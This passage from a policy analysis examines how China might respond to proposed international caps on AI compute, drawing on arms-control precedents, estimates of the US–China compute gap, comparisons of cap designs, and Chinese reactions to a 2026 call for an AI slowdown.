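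China has been more willing to discuss nuclear risks than the number of weapons, but even those discussions depend on the wider rivalry. It held arms-control talks with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. That objection concerned China's own security, not fairness or the size of its arsenal.

### Fairness is also an arms-control argument

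China makes fairness arguments about nuclear weapons too. For years its officials have said that the countries with the largest arsenals bear a "special and primary" responsibility for disarmament. They say these countries must make drastic and verifiable cuts first, and smaller nuclear powers will join later. This argument has much the same structure as the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in the climate treaties.

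China did not invent the principle that states with the most important nuclear arsenals bear a special responsibility. The UN General Assembly agreed to it in 1978 at a special session on disarmament. The principle depends on the size of a country's arsenal rather than its wealth, so China could keep using it however rich it became. Any country with a smaller arsenal can use it, and so can a country with fewer chips.

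Extra American cuts in nuclear weapons, unlike extra cuts in emissions, also reduce a military advantage over China. In arms control, a fairness argument and a power argument can therefore support the same demand. If Chinese diplomats asked for differentiated duties under a compute cap, the request alone would not show that they were thinking about development. The effect of those duties would be better evidence of their motive.

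China's choice of target suggests that power influences its position on arms limits. An earlier statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs assigned the special responsibility to both the United States and Russia. In October 2026 Mao mentioned only the American duty, but she was answering a question about Trump. On the same day, Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, demanded cuts from "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). That state is Russia by the Stockholm institute's figures, but Li also criticised the pursuit of the world's "most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", which appears to refer to American policy. If China had applied the principle neutrally, it would have put at least as much pressure on Russia.

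Arguments from historical responsibility appear in arms control as well as climate talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons in another country to supply the money, technology and experts to destroy them. China has pressed Japan to do this for weapons left behind after the Second World War, and the State Council Information Office complains that Japan has missed four deadlines. Japan's duty arises from a specific act by an identifiable state. China would have no similar basis for claiming that the United States owed it something for an early lead in AI, because building data centres first did China no comparable harm.

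### The right to peaceful technology

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a major arms-control treaty, explicitly provides for development. It took effect in 1970 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China. All other members give up nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV protects every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members that can share equipment and knowledge to do so, with attention to the needs of developing regions.

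China is behind the United States in nuclear weapons, but it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as a recognized nuclear-weapon state. The treaty allows China to keep weapons that about 190 other countries have no right to build, so China does not object to every unequal rule.

Even so, China presents itself as a defender of countries that want access to technology. In the white paper, it accuses a handful of countries of using non-proliferation as an excuse to restrict developing countries' peaceful use of science, and it criticises their "small yard with high fences", an American phrase for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. In 2021 it sponsored a UN resolution calling for undue restrictions to be removed. It makes the same argument about military AI, where it wants to eliminate "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" so that all countries can develop technology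 for peaceful purposes. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that another Chinese official, Sun Xiaobo, called for both stronger arms control and more cooperation on peaceful technology in a speech at the UN in October 2026.

China interprets the right to peaceful technology more narrowly for its rivals. In his October speech, Li defended developing countries' access to nuclear energy, then called for "strict constraint" on a country that was accumulating plutonium with no credible civilian use. He did not name Japan, but he described its policies. Whether or not his complaint is justified, China seems to weigh that right against its own security, as other governments do.

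The NPT's bargain has inspired proposals for AI, including O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz discusses in a review of the nuclear analogy. Under this scheme, member states would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries outside the agreement. Hatz notes that clubs of advanced states risk deepening global inequality. China's view of such a scheme would probably depend heavily on its place in it. As a founding member with a large chip stock, it could offer access to poorer countries and gain influence, but if it received American chips under American conditions, it would be in the position its own diplomats call unjust.

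### How far the nuclear record applies to compute

Nuclear weapons contribute almost nothing to economic growth, so limits on testing or warheads threatened little of China's civilian income. Its negotiators therefore had little reason to bring up economic development, except when discussing peaceful nuclear explosions. A compute cap could affect factories, hospitals and banks, so the nuclear cases may understate how much China would care about growth in an AI negotiation.

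China's record on nuclear arms may also make it look more tolerant of being behind than it would be in AI. A few hundred nuclear weapons that can survive an attack may be enough to deter an enemy with thousands, and China lived with a much smaller arsenal for decades. No amount of compute is obviously enough, so a gap that China could accept in warheads might alarm it in chips. The two countries are also only months apart in AI, which makes China's position more like that of Japan, a strong naval power that resented a fixed second place.

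Chemical weapons offer a better precedent for a technology with many civilian uses. By the end of 2024, international inspectors had made 701 visits to Chinese sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them to civilian industrial plants, according to the State Council Information Office. China reports more inspections than any other member. This is substantial evidence that it can accept foreign inspectors in a large civilian industry. But the convention bans chemical weapons for everyone and does not limit the size of the chemical industry. A compute cap would limit the AI industry, and an inspector in a data centre might learn more about China's military than one in a fertiliser plant.

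The evidence is also weak because it is old. China signed a limit in only one of the three nuclear cases, the test ban. That was thirty years ago, when China was much poorer and seeking acceptance after violently suppressing the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Johnston's research ends in 2000. A more powerful China may care less about disapproval, or may care more because it now claims to lead on global governance. Reputation would also work differently in a two-country compute deal. China would have stood out by refusing the test ban in 1996, but it would not stand out for refusing a compute deal if the United States refused as well.

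These few cases fit more than one pattern. China has accepted rules that apply equally to everyone, even when their effects were unequal, as with the test ban. It has resisted talks that would probably set a lower limit for China than for its rivals. If this pattern holds, China might sign a compute cap with the same ceiling for both countries. But China also finished its nuclear tests before it accepted the ban, and it has delayed talks on warheads while its arsenal grows. If timing explains its choices better, China would put off even an equal cap until its laboratories had caught up.

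## What would each kind of cap do to China's position?

An equal ceiling on compute would erase the American lead, while a freeze would preserve it. China's response would depend on how far behind it is when talks begin and on whether it expects to catch up without a deal.

### How far behind China is

Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running record by the research group Epoch AI. That is a ratio of about 7:1. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, and projects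 141,000 in early 2028.

China's share of AI compute depends on how compute is measured. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and that share had fallen over time. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures compute by electrical power and puts China's share at about 11 per cent, presumably higher because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

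Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI notes that this estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. A cap on the chips inside each country's borders would miss these rented chips too.

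China's models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chip stock. Epoch AI found that they trailed American models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, on an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

More recent comparisons differ. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Two months later, Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, with a score of 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

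Part of that drop came from a change in the test. The same Kimi model ranked fourth before late October, when Artificial Analysis added harder software and research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new test shows a gap that older ones missed. That seems plausible, since long, difficult tasks matter most for cyber operations and AI research. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months.

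A seven-month lag also doesn't mean that China would catch up seven months after the United States stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American laboratories paused, distillation would help China less and less, as diffusion does in Gan's model.

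### Five caps on the same two stocks

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and China has 20. This 5:1 ratio is illustrative and puts China closer to the leader than the 7:1 ratio above.

| Design | Leader | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | 5:1 | 80 |
| 50 per cent cut for both | 50 | 10 | 5:1 | 40 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1:1 | 0 |
| Growth allowance for China | 100 | 60 | about 1.7:1 | 40 |
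| Limit per training run | 100 | 20 | 5:1 | 80 |

The 50 per cent cut and the growth allowance leave the same gap of 40 units, but China would hardly see them as equivalent. If each unit runs one team of AI agents that look for software flaws, the cut leaves the leader with five teams for each Chinese one, as before, while the allowance leaves it with fewer than two. Absolute amounts matter when a task needs a minimum of compute. If an attack on a power grid took 30 units, only the leader could mount one now, and it still could after the 50 per cent cut. Neither could after a 75 per cent cut, which would leave the leader with 25 units and China with 5.

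Under the equal ceiling, the leader would lose 80 units of compute. China would lose none of its current compute but would have to give up all further growth. The growth allowance would let the leader keep everything it already has. Its ratio of 100 to 60 happens to match the 5:3 naval ratio that Japan signed in 1922 and later rejected. China might resent the ratio less than Japan did, because it would be growing towards it from well below.

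A growth allowance does little for China if it can't get the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia made 100 of the example's units a year, Huawei would make fewer than four, and at that rate China would need more than ten years to add 40.

Huawei's share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if it loses access to foreign memory chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and to get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of roughly 100 to 1. The United States could therefore agree to a generous allowance for China and still keep most of its lead by refusing to export chips. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for a supply of chips as well as an allowance.

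Under a limit per training run, both countries would have enough chips to train the largest permitted model. Many proposals set the limit at around 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, Horinger could finish a run of that size in a little over four hours, and Colossus 2 in under twenty minutes. The leader would still have five times as many chips with which to run its models, test new algorithms and prepare for when the limit rises.

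Raising or ending a cap may also favour the leader. Finke imagines a limit on training compute that signatories raise in steps as they meet agreed conditions. Finke also warns that if a cap had a fixed expiry date, developers could spend the time before it preparing to speed up. If the limit suddenly rose a thousandfold, Horinger would need about six months to complete the largest permitted run, while Colossus 2 would need less than two weeks.

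Gan's formulas can be used to compare the designs, with the added assumption that each country's share of control over AI matches its share of compute. Under the freeze, China's share is a sixth, so keeping to the deal is worth 1.3 to China, a race 0.2 and a successful breakout 3.2. Deterring China takes 0.084 findings a month, about twice the 0.041 that it would pay for.

The equal ceiling also fails, but because of the leader. The leader gets 2.5 from the deal and 1.8 from racing with its present advantage. That gain justifies only enough inspection to produce 0.026 findings a month, and the deal needs 0.032. The growth allowance also falls short, since it needs 0.051 and the leader's gain justifies only 0.043. If inspections cost a fifth less, both deals would hold, but the freeze would still fail. These calculations assume a 12-month response window throughout, which makes the deals that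 bring China closer look better than they should, because Gan finds that near-equals are harder to police.

A freeze or a percentage cut also needs an agreed starting figure. If a third of China's 20 units were smuggled, Beijing could declare all 20 and in effect admit the smuggling, or declare about 13 and begin the treaty with seven hidden. Declaring 13 would make the official ratio of American to Chinese compute nearly 8:1. An equal ceiling avoids this problem at the start, because each side only has to prove that it is below the same number.

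### The MIRI agreement

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. The cluster limit is set this low so that a secret banned run on 16 H100-equivalents would take about two and a half years at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

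An equal ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on new training runs would force American developers to cut back more than Chinese ones. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would be limited to about a quarter of that. The American company xAI used perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, though this estimate is speculative, and would be limited to about one five-hundredth of that.

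The threshold would determine which country gives up more of its current practice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. In 2025, a limit of 10^25 would have allowed DeepSeek's R1 but barred Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. A limit of 10^24 would have barred all three. Some of the reviewed proposals would also let an international laboratory train models above the threshold. China's view of such a laboratory would probably depend on whether China received the models and had a say in running the laboratory.

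Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This seems right for future models but too strong for existing models and chips. The agreement would let people continue using current AI, so American companies would keep the better models they had trained before it began. They would also keep most of the chips that run them.

The agreement would restrict research that might otherwise help China catch up. MIRI's *Summary* lists research on more efficient chips, new ways of making them, and training methods that need much less compute. Huawei plans to make up for its weaker factories with a chip that stacks circuits vertically. Epoch AI does not expect that chip before 2030, and the agreement might stop work on it. A halt could last for decades, which could leave China seven months behind the United States for that long.

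China's largest gain would be in political standing. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that governs the agreement, which would act by unanimous consent. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run, so a Chinese inspector could block an American company's run. China has no comparable power over American AI now. American inspectors would have the same power over Chinese companies and would see inside Chinese data centres.

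Leaving the agreement would be hard because a country would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the council could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. This would protect each side from a breakout, but it would also stop China from joining, building up its chip industry for a few years and then leaving to race.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from which Gan's model starts, would let AI advance much further before stopping it. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments would make the deal in 2029 and begin the pause in 2035, once AI matched top human experts. Meanwhile, companies in several countries would scale up slowly under a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). During the pause, each government would declare its compute, inspectors would count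 chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

The agreement's effect on China's position depends on how far Chinese companies catch up with American ones between 2029 and 2035. If they draw level before the pause, the agreement would hold both countries to the same capability ceiling. If they don't, the pause would preserve whatever lead the American companies still had. The plan's research transparency would help them catch up, because a follower has more to learn from a leader's methods than the leader has from the follower's.

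The United States would probably still have many more chips than China. Europe 2031 assumes, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, that China's share of world compute will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031. Europe would have about 5 per cent and other countries 11 per cent, leaving 69 per cent for the United States, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute would still be between 4:1 and 5:1.

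Plan A would do much less harm to growth than the MIRI agreement. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discusses a slowdown in which the economy still roughly doubles each year. If that were even partly right, a Chinese government that cared mainly about development would have little reason to object. Its remaining objections would concern rank, access and who controls the inspectors. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as fundamentally an arms control deal.

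If China refuses to sign, the United States might slow down anyway rather than race. tilmanr and Schaeffer also discuss a version of Plan A in which American companies slow down together even though no deal with China is possible. Scher and colleagues think an American pause without China might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If Beijing expected the United States to slow down regardless, it could gain ground without accepting inspections, so it would demand more in return for signing.

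### A deal that monitors mainly the United States

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical future in which monitoring falls mostly on the United States and China receives benefits. Monitoring would be divided this way because inspecting American data centres alone would cover most of the world's AI compute. China would expose fewer secrets and be compensated for staying behind.

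Such a deal would leave China safer from an American breakout but still dependent on the United States. If the benefits were money or the use of American models, Washington could stop them. If they were chips, the deal would become a growth allowance, and inspectors would soon have to spend more time in China.

Scher and Thiergart point out that verification is easier when compute is concentrated in few countries, and they mention export controls as a way to achieve this. The easiest agreement to verify would therefore be one in which China has very few chips. An agreement that let China catch up would need more inspectors in more places.

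They also discuss hardware that might soften this conflict. Engineers could put chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the far larger flow of data that training across many groups requires. China could then have more compute for its factories and hospitals without gaining as much ability to train frontier models. A defence ministry might still value these chips, because they could run finished models like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

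### Why a freeze tells us little about China's motives

China should reject a freeze at 100 to 20 whether it judges a cap by its right to develop or by its relative power. The freeze would keep its companies from growing beyond a fifth of the leader's compute, and it would leave the leader five times as strong. Under either framing, China should welcome an allowance to reach 60, which offers it more growth and a better ratio. Refusing a freeze would therefore not show which framing China was using, even if its diplomats explained the refusal entirely in terms of one of them.

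This holds only if China expects to catch up. Suppose that without a deal the leader would grow to 800 units in three years and China to 100. The ratio would worsen to 8:1 and the gap would widen to 700 units. A government concerned with relative power would then have reason to accept a freeze at 5:1, while one concerned with development would prefer growing to 100 units over staying at 20. China's response to a freeze would therefore be good evidence of which it cared about more.

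The forecasts conflict on which situation China is in. *Europe 2031* assumes that China's share of compute will rise, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei suggest that China's own chips will fall further behind Nvidia's for at least two years. New compute capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so the absolute gap between the two countries would grow rapidly even if the ratio stayed constant. China's leaders would act on their own expectations, which may be more optimistic than either forecast.

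### Two offers that would separate the framings

A better test would set growth against power, so that China could have more of one only by accepting less of the other.

An access offer would keep China at 20 units of compute and the United States at 100 permanently. In return, Chinese factories, hospitals and banks would get cheap use of the best American models, and the United States would pay China an annual income. The development framing predicts that China would accept if the models and money were worth more to its economy than the chips it gave up. The security framing predicts that China would refuse, because the United States would still have five times as much compute and could cut off access during a crisis over Taiwan.

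The other way is a low equal ceiling of 10 units each. China would have to give up half its compute, and the leader would have to give up nine tenths. A ceiling of 20 would be a weaker test because China would lose nothing at first. At 10, the security framing predicts that China would accept, since it would have as much compute as a rival that had been far ahead. The development framing predicts that China would refuse, because Chinese businesses would lose compute they already use and get nothing in return.

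| Offer | Development framing | Security framing |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, if China expects to catch up | Refuse | Refuse |
| Growth allowance | Accept | Accept |
| Access offer | Accept | Refuse |
| Low equal ceiling | Refuse | Accept |

A government that cares about both growth and power is harder to predict. Let v be the income China would give up for one more percentage point of the two countries' combined compute. Suppose China expects to have 25 per cent of that total without a deal. Suppose also that the access offer would raise its income by 10, and that the low equal ceiling would reduce it by 10 through lost growth.

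The access offer would hold China at 20 units out of 120, or 16.7 per cent. That is 8.3 percentage points below the share it expects, so China accepts if v is less than 10/8.3, or 1.2. The equal ceiling would give China 50 per cent, a gain of 25 points, so it accepts if v is more than 10/25, or 0.4. A government with a v of 0.2 accepts only the access offer and one with a v of 2 accepts only the equal ceiling, as the two framings predict. But a government with a v of 0.8 accepts both, and an observer who saw only one of its answers would misjudge how single-minded it was.

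Negotiators could remove the overlap by cutting the income in the access offer from 10 to about 3.3. Both cut-offs would then be 0.4, and almost every government would accept exactly one of the offers. A government's choice would still show only whether its v was above or below 0.4. The result also depends on China's private forecast. If China expected to stay at 16.7 per cent without a deal, the access offer would not reduce its power, and even a government obsessed with security might take the money.

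The offer of access to closed models might also be worth only a few months of progress to China. China can already use open-weight models without American permission, and these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Distrust could lead China to refuse either offer, whatever its motives. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States, and a government that cared only about growth might still hesitate to make its hospitals depend on American models too. A government that cared only about power might refuse the equal ceiling if it thought the United States would hide chips. China's response would be better evidence of its motives if it could store copies of the models on its own machines and if inspectors could reliably find hidden chips.

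China might also accept a low equal ceiling because it feared losing control of AI, without caring much about its rank. Proposing a 50 per cent cut for both countries would help test whether this was its motive. The cut would slow China's growth and leave the ratio at 5:1, so a government that accepted it would probably be worried about the danger.

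## What does China say when it is asked to slow down?

Nobody has offered China either of the two deals that would distinguish the development framing from the security framing. China came closest to being asked directly in September 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown and reporters asked Beijing for its view. By then, China had been telling other governments for three years how it thought the world should govern AI.

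### What China tells other governments

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China claims in the initiative that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. China also promises to keep AI under human control, and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. The latter phrase fits American controls on chip exports.

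In July 2025 the Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for more computing power, data centres and clean electricity, and for help to poorer countries in using AI. The plan treats compute as infrastructure the world needs more of, so a ceiling on all compute would conflict with it, though a limit on the largest training runs would still allow a modest data centre in Kenya or Laos. Premier Li Qiang proposed an international body for AI cooperation at the same time, and the World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai in 2026.

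Xi himself opened that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that its development must therefore be for the good of humanity, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s vision for global AI governance is inclusive* (2026). This remark is about what AI should be developed for, and in the passages the newspaper quotes, Xi doesn't ask anyone to slow down. He made four general points, on openness and innovation, safety and control, respect between civilisations, and better global governance.

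Xi also warned against creating new historical injustices in the AI era. His warning resembles the climate argument about past emissions, but he was talking about a future injustice and did not claim that the United States already owed anyone a debt.

China was one of the countries asking for lighter duties and for help in climate talks, but in AI diplomacy it mostly offers help. According to the South China Morning Post, China presents itself as the country that can meet poorer countries' need for electricity, computing power and training. Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that China's ambassador Jia Guide, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, called China an "advocate, promoter and pioneer" in building other countries' AI capacity.

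A country that supplies compute to others can still use the development argument against a cap. If a treaty counted every chip on Chinese soil, compute that China lent to Ethiopian hospitals would count toward China's cap, and Chinese diplomats could object on Ethiopia's behalf. The objection would be about fairness, and it would also protect a source of Chinese influence.

### What Amodei asked for

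On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

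The plan had three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Companies would keep training models throughout.

The chip limits in Amodei's essay were aimed at China and were not a compute cap. He asked the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also wanted it to stop smugglers and keep Chinese users from renting compute in foreign data centres. The essay also targeted distillation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes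 his hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

In *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), the news site Guancha (观察者网) reported two more conditions to Chinese readers: any slowdown in the near term should protect the lead of the United States and its allies, and any agreement with China would need strict verification.

In Amodei's plan, the slowdown and the chip controls depend on each other. If Chinese laboratories advanced at 80 per cent of the speed American ones could reach, the American ones could slow to 80 per cent and keep their lead. If chip controls held the Chinese laboratories to 50 per cent, the American ones could slow to 50 per cent, or slow only to 60 per cent and widen their lead. The restrictions on China let American laboratories slow down without losing their lead, so Chinese commentators who called the plan containment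 were describing something Amodei had openly proposed.

If China ignored an American slowdown, it would take the lead, and no inspectors were in place to prevent that. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). It gave him a reason for the link that did not depend on wanting to hold China back for its own sake. He kept the two parts together in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarised the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

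For China, this is worse than a freeze, because the package would at least preserve the American lead and preferably widen it. China would have reason to refuse under either framing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to frontier compute.

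The request came in an essay by a company executive, who could not bind the United States. President Trump rejected a slowdown the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". On the Monday he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Chinese officials therefore had no offer to accept or refuse when they commented on the essay.

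### Who answered, and which question

Some foreign coverage merged several Chinese statements into one reply from "Beijing". The statements came from different speakers, and one of the most quoted predates the essay.

On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was responding to American charges that Chinese companies had copied capabilities from American models through distillation. Stan presents very similar words as the ministry's verdict on the essay, but the Global Times report that Stan cites dates the ministry's statement to days before the essay. The statement is therefore poor evidence of how the ministry views a slowdown.

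This is still the most specific official statement about compute. The spokesperson said that Washington wanted to keep its monopoly in computing power and data, and to prevent other countries from sharing in the results of AI innovation. The first complaint is about relative power and the second is about access. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, and offered talks based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". An equal ceiling would fit the principle of equality better than a freeze or Amodei's package would.

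On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the slowdown debate by saying that AI's development affected the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote open and inclusive development. He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (English wording from Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

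What Guo meant depends partly on what the reporter asked him, and accounts differ. Xinhua's Chinese-language report says the question was about calls by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk to slow AI down. Castillo and Chan describe a question about Amodei's essay, and a later Global Times article specifies the essay's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Guo was dismissing fears about AI if he was answering the question Xinhua reported, but fears about China if he was answering the one Global Times reported. His Chinese phrase, literally "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", covers both.

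Guo seems to have chosen a phrase broad enough to avoid the question. He did not say whether China would slow down, or on what terms. Xinhua's Chinese headline interprets the phrase as a reference to narratives about an AI threat, but that reading seems less likely, because an editor chose the headline and China's own leaders warn of threats from AI.

The "Cold War playbook" accusation came from an editorial in Global Times, a state-run tabloid. It said that Amodei really wanted to curb China's development, uphold American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. It also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. This argument uses Amodei's concern for safety as a reason to include China, and it is compatible with an agreement on equal terms. Global Times is useful evidence of the arguments the authorities allow and encourage, but its editors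 can be far ruder than a diplomat and do not commit the government to anything.

Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security wrote in an article that China should speed up its system for preventing and managing AI risks. The Associated Press' updated report describes what appears to be the same article, in which a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The official evidently feared both AI itself and American dominance of it.

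### What Chinese commentators objected to

Many of the Chinese academics and industry analysts Global Times consulted made the point about relative power. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" or to constrain other countries' development. He came close to objecting to a freeze, whoever proposed it, but Chen's article does not quote him objecting to limits that would apply equally.

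Others blamed commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic was facing strong competition from Chinese open-source models and wanted to protect its position. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company becomes more important to policymakers and gains a higher valuation when people see its product as decisive for national security. He also said long-term risks should be taken seriously.

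Another version of this argument concerns latecomers. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, accused American companies of turning a short-term lead into lasting institutional barriers, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Liu Dian of Fudan University added that safety tests and audits would burden later entrants most, because established companies can absorb the cost. A $20 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 10 per cent at one with $200 million. The argument resembles developing countries' complaint about climate rules, but it applies equally to a small company in California. American critics made it too, and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's proposal regulatory capture.

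The commentators also doubted that anyone would slow down. Global Times listed Anthropic's recent commitments to buy compute, including $35 billion with one supplier, $45 billion with another and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. These commitments are a fair challenge to a company that asks for restraint, but they don't prove bad faith. Amodei had proposed slower improvement in capabilities, and a company can use extra chips to serve customers. Still, a pause that lets chips accumulate makes a breakout quicker, as Gan's model shows, so a Chinese planner would have reason to worry about how those chips might be used later.

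Some of the analysts went further and argued that it made no difference which side won the American debate. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) interviewed experts who said that technology companies that wanted to slow down and officials who refused to do so shared the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, another telecoms analyst, said that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The analysts may be right about some people's motives, but if both a slowdown and its opposite count as containment, we cannot use their theory to work out which American proposal would satisfy China.

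None of these officials or commentators argued that China should get a higher ceiling because it was poorer than the United States. They often used the word "development", which in this debate can mean either improving AI or a country's rise out of poverty. When Global Times complains of an attempt to curb "China's AI development", the word mostly has the first meaning, and a rich country could make the same complaint.

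Pride may partly explain why the argument that China is backward was absent in September. Global Times reported in the same week that Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads and accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, ahead of the American share. It can't easily plead that China is backward while telling its readers that China is catching up. The absence also reflects what Amodei had written, which attacked China as a rival and so naturally drew an answer about rivalry.

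Global Times, a state newspaper, chose which experts to quote, and its reporters wrote mostly in English for readers abroad. The agreement among the dozen experts it quoted therefore doesn't show how common their view is in China.

### Three arguments in one Party journal

The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a longer and calmer article on 16 November, Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). It combines the argument about poor countries, the fear of losing control and criticism of American export controls.

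On inequality, Qing cites World Bank figures that place 87 per cent of large AI models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital in a few developed countries. Many developing countries lack the computing infrastructure and local-language data to build models, and they have little say over the rules. China presumably accounts for much of the remaining 13 per cent of models, so the figures describe other countries' lack of AI resources better than China's. Qing's remedies are also meant for other countries. Poorer countries would receive compute, training and lightweight applications, and Qing lists nothing that China itself should receive.

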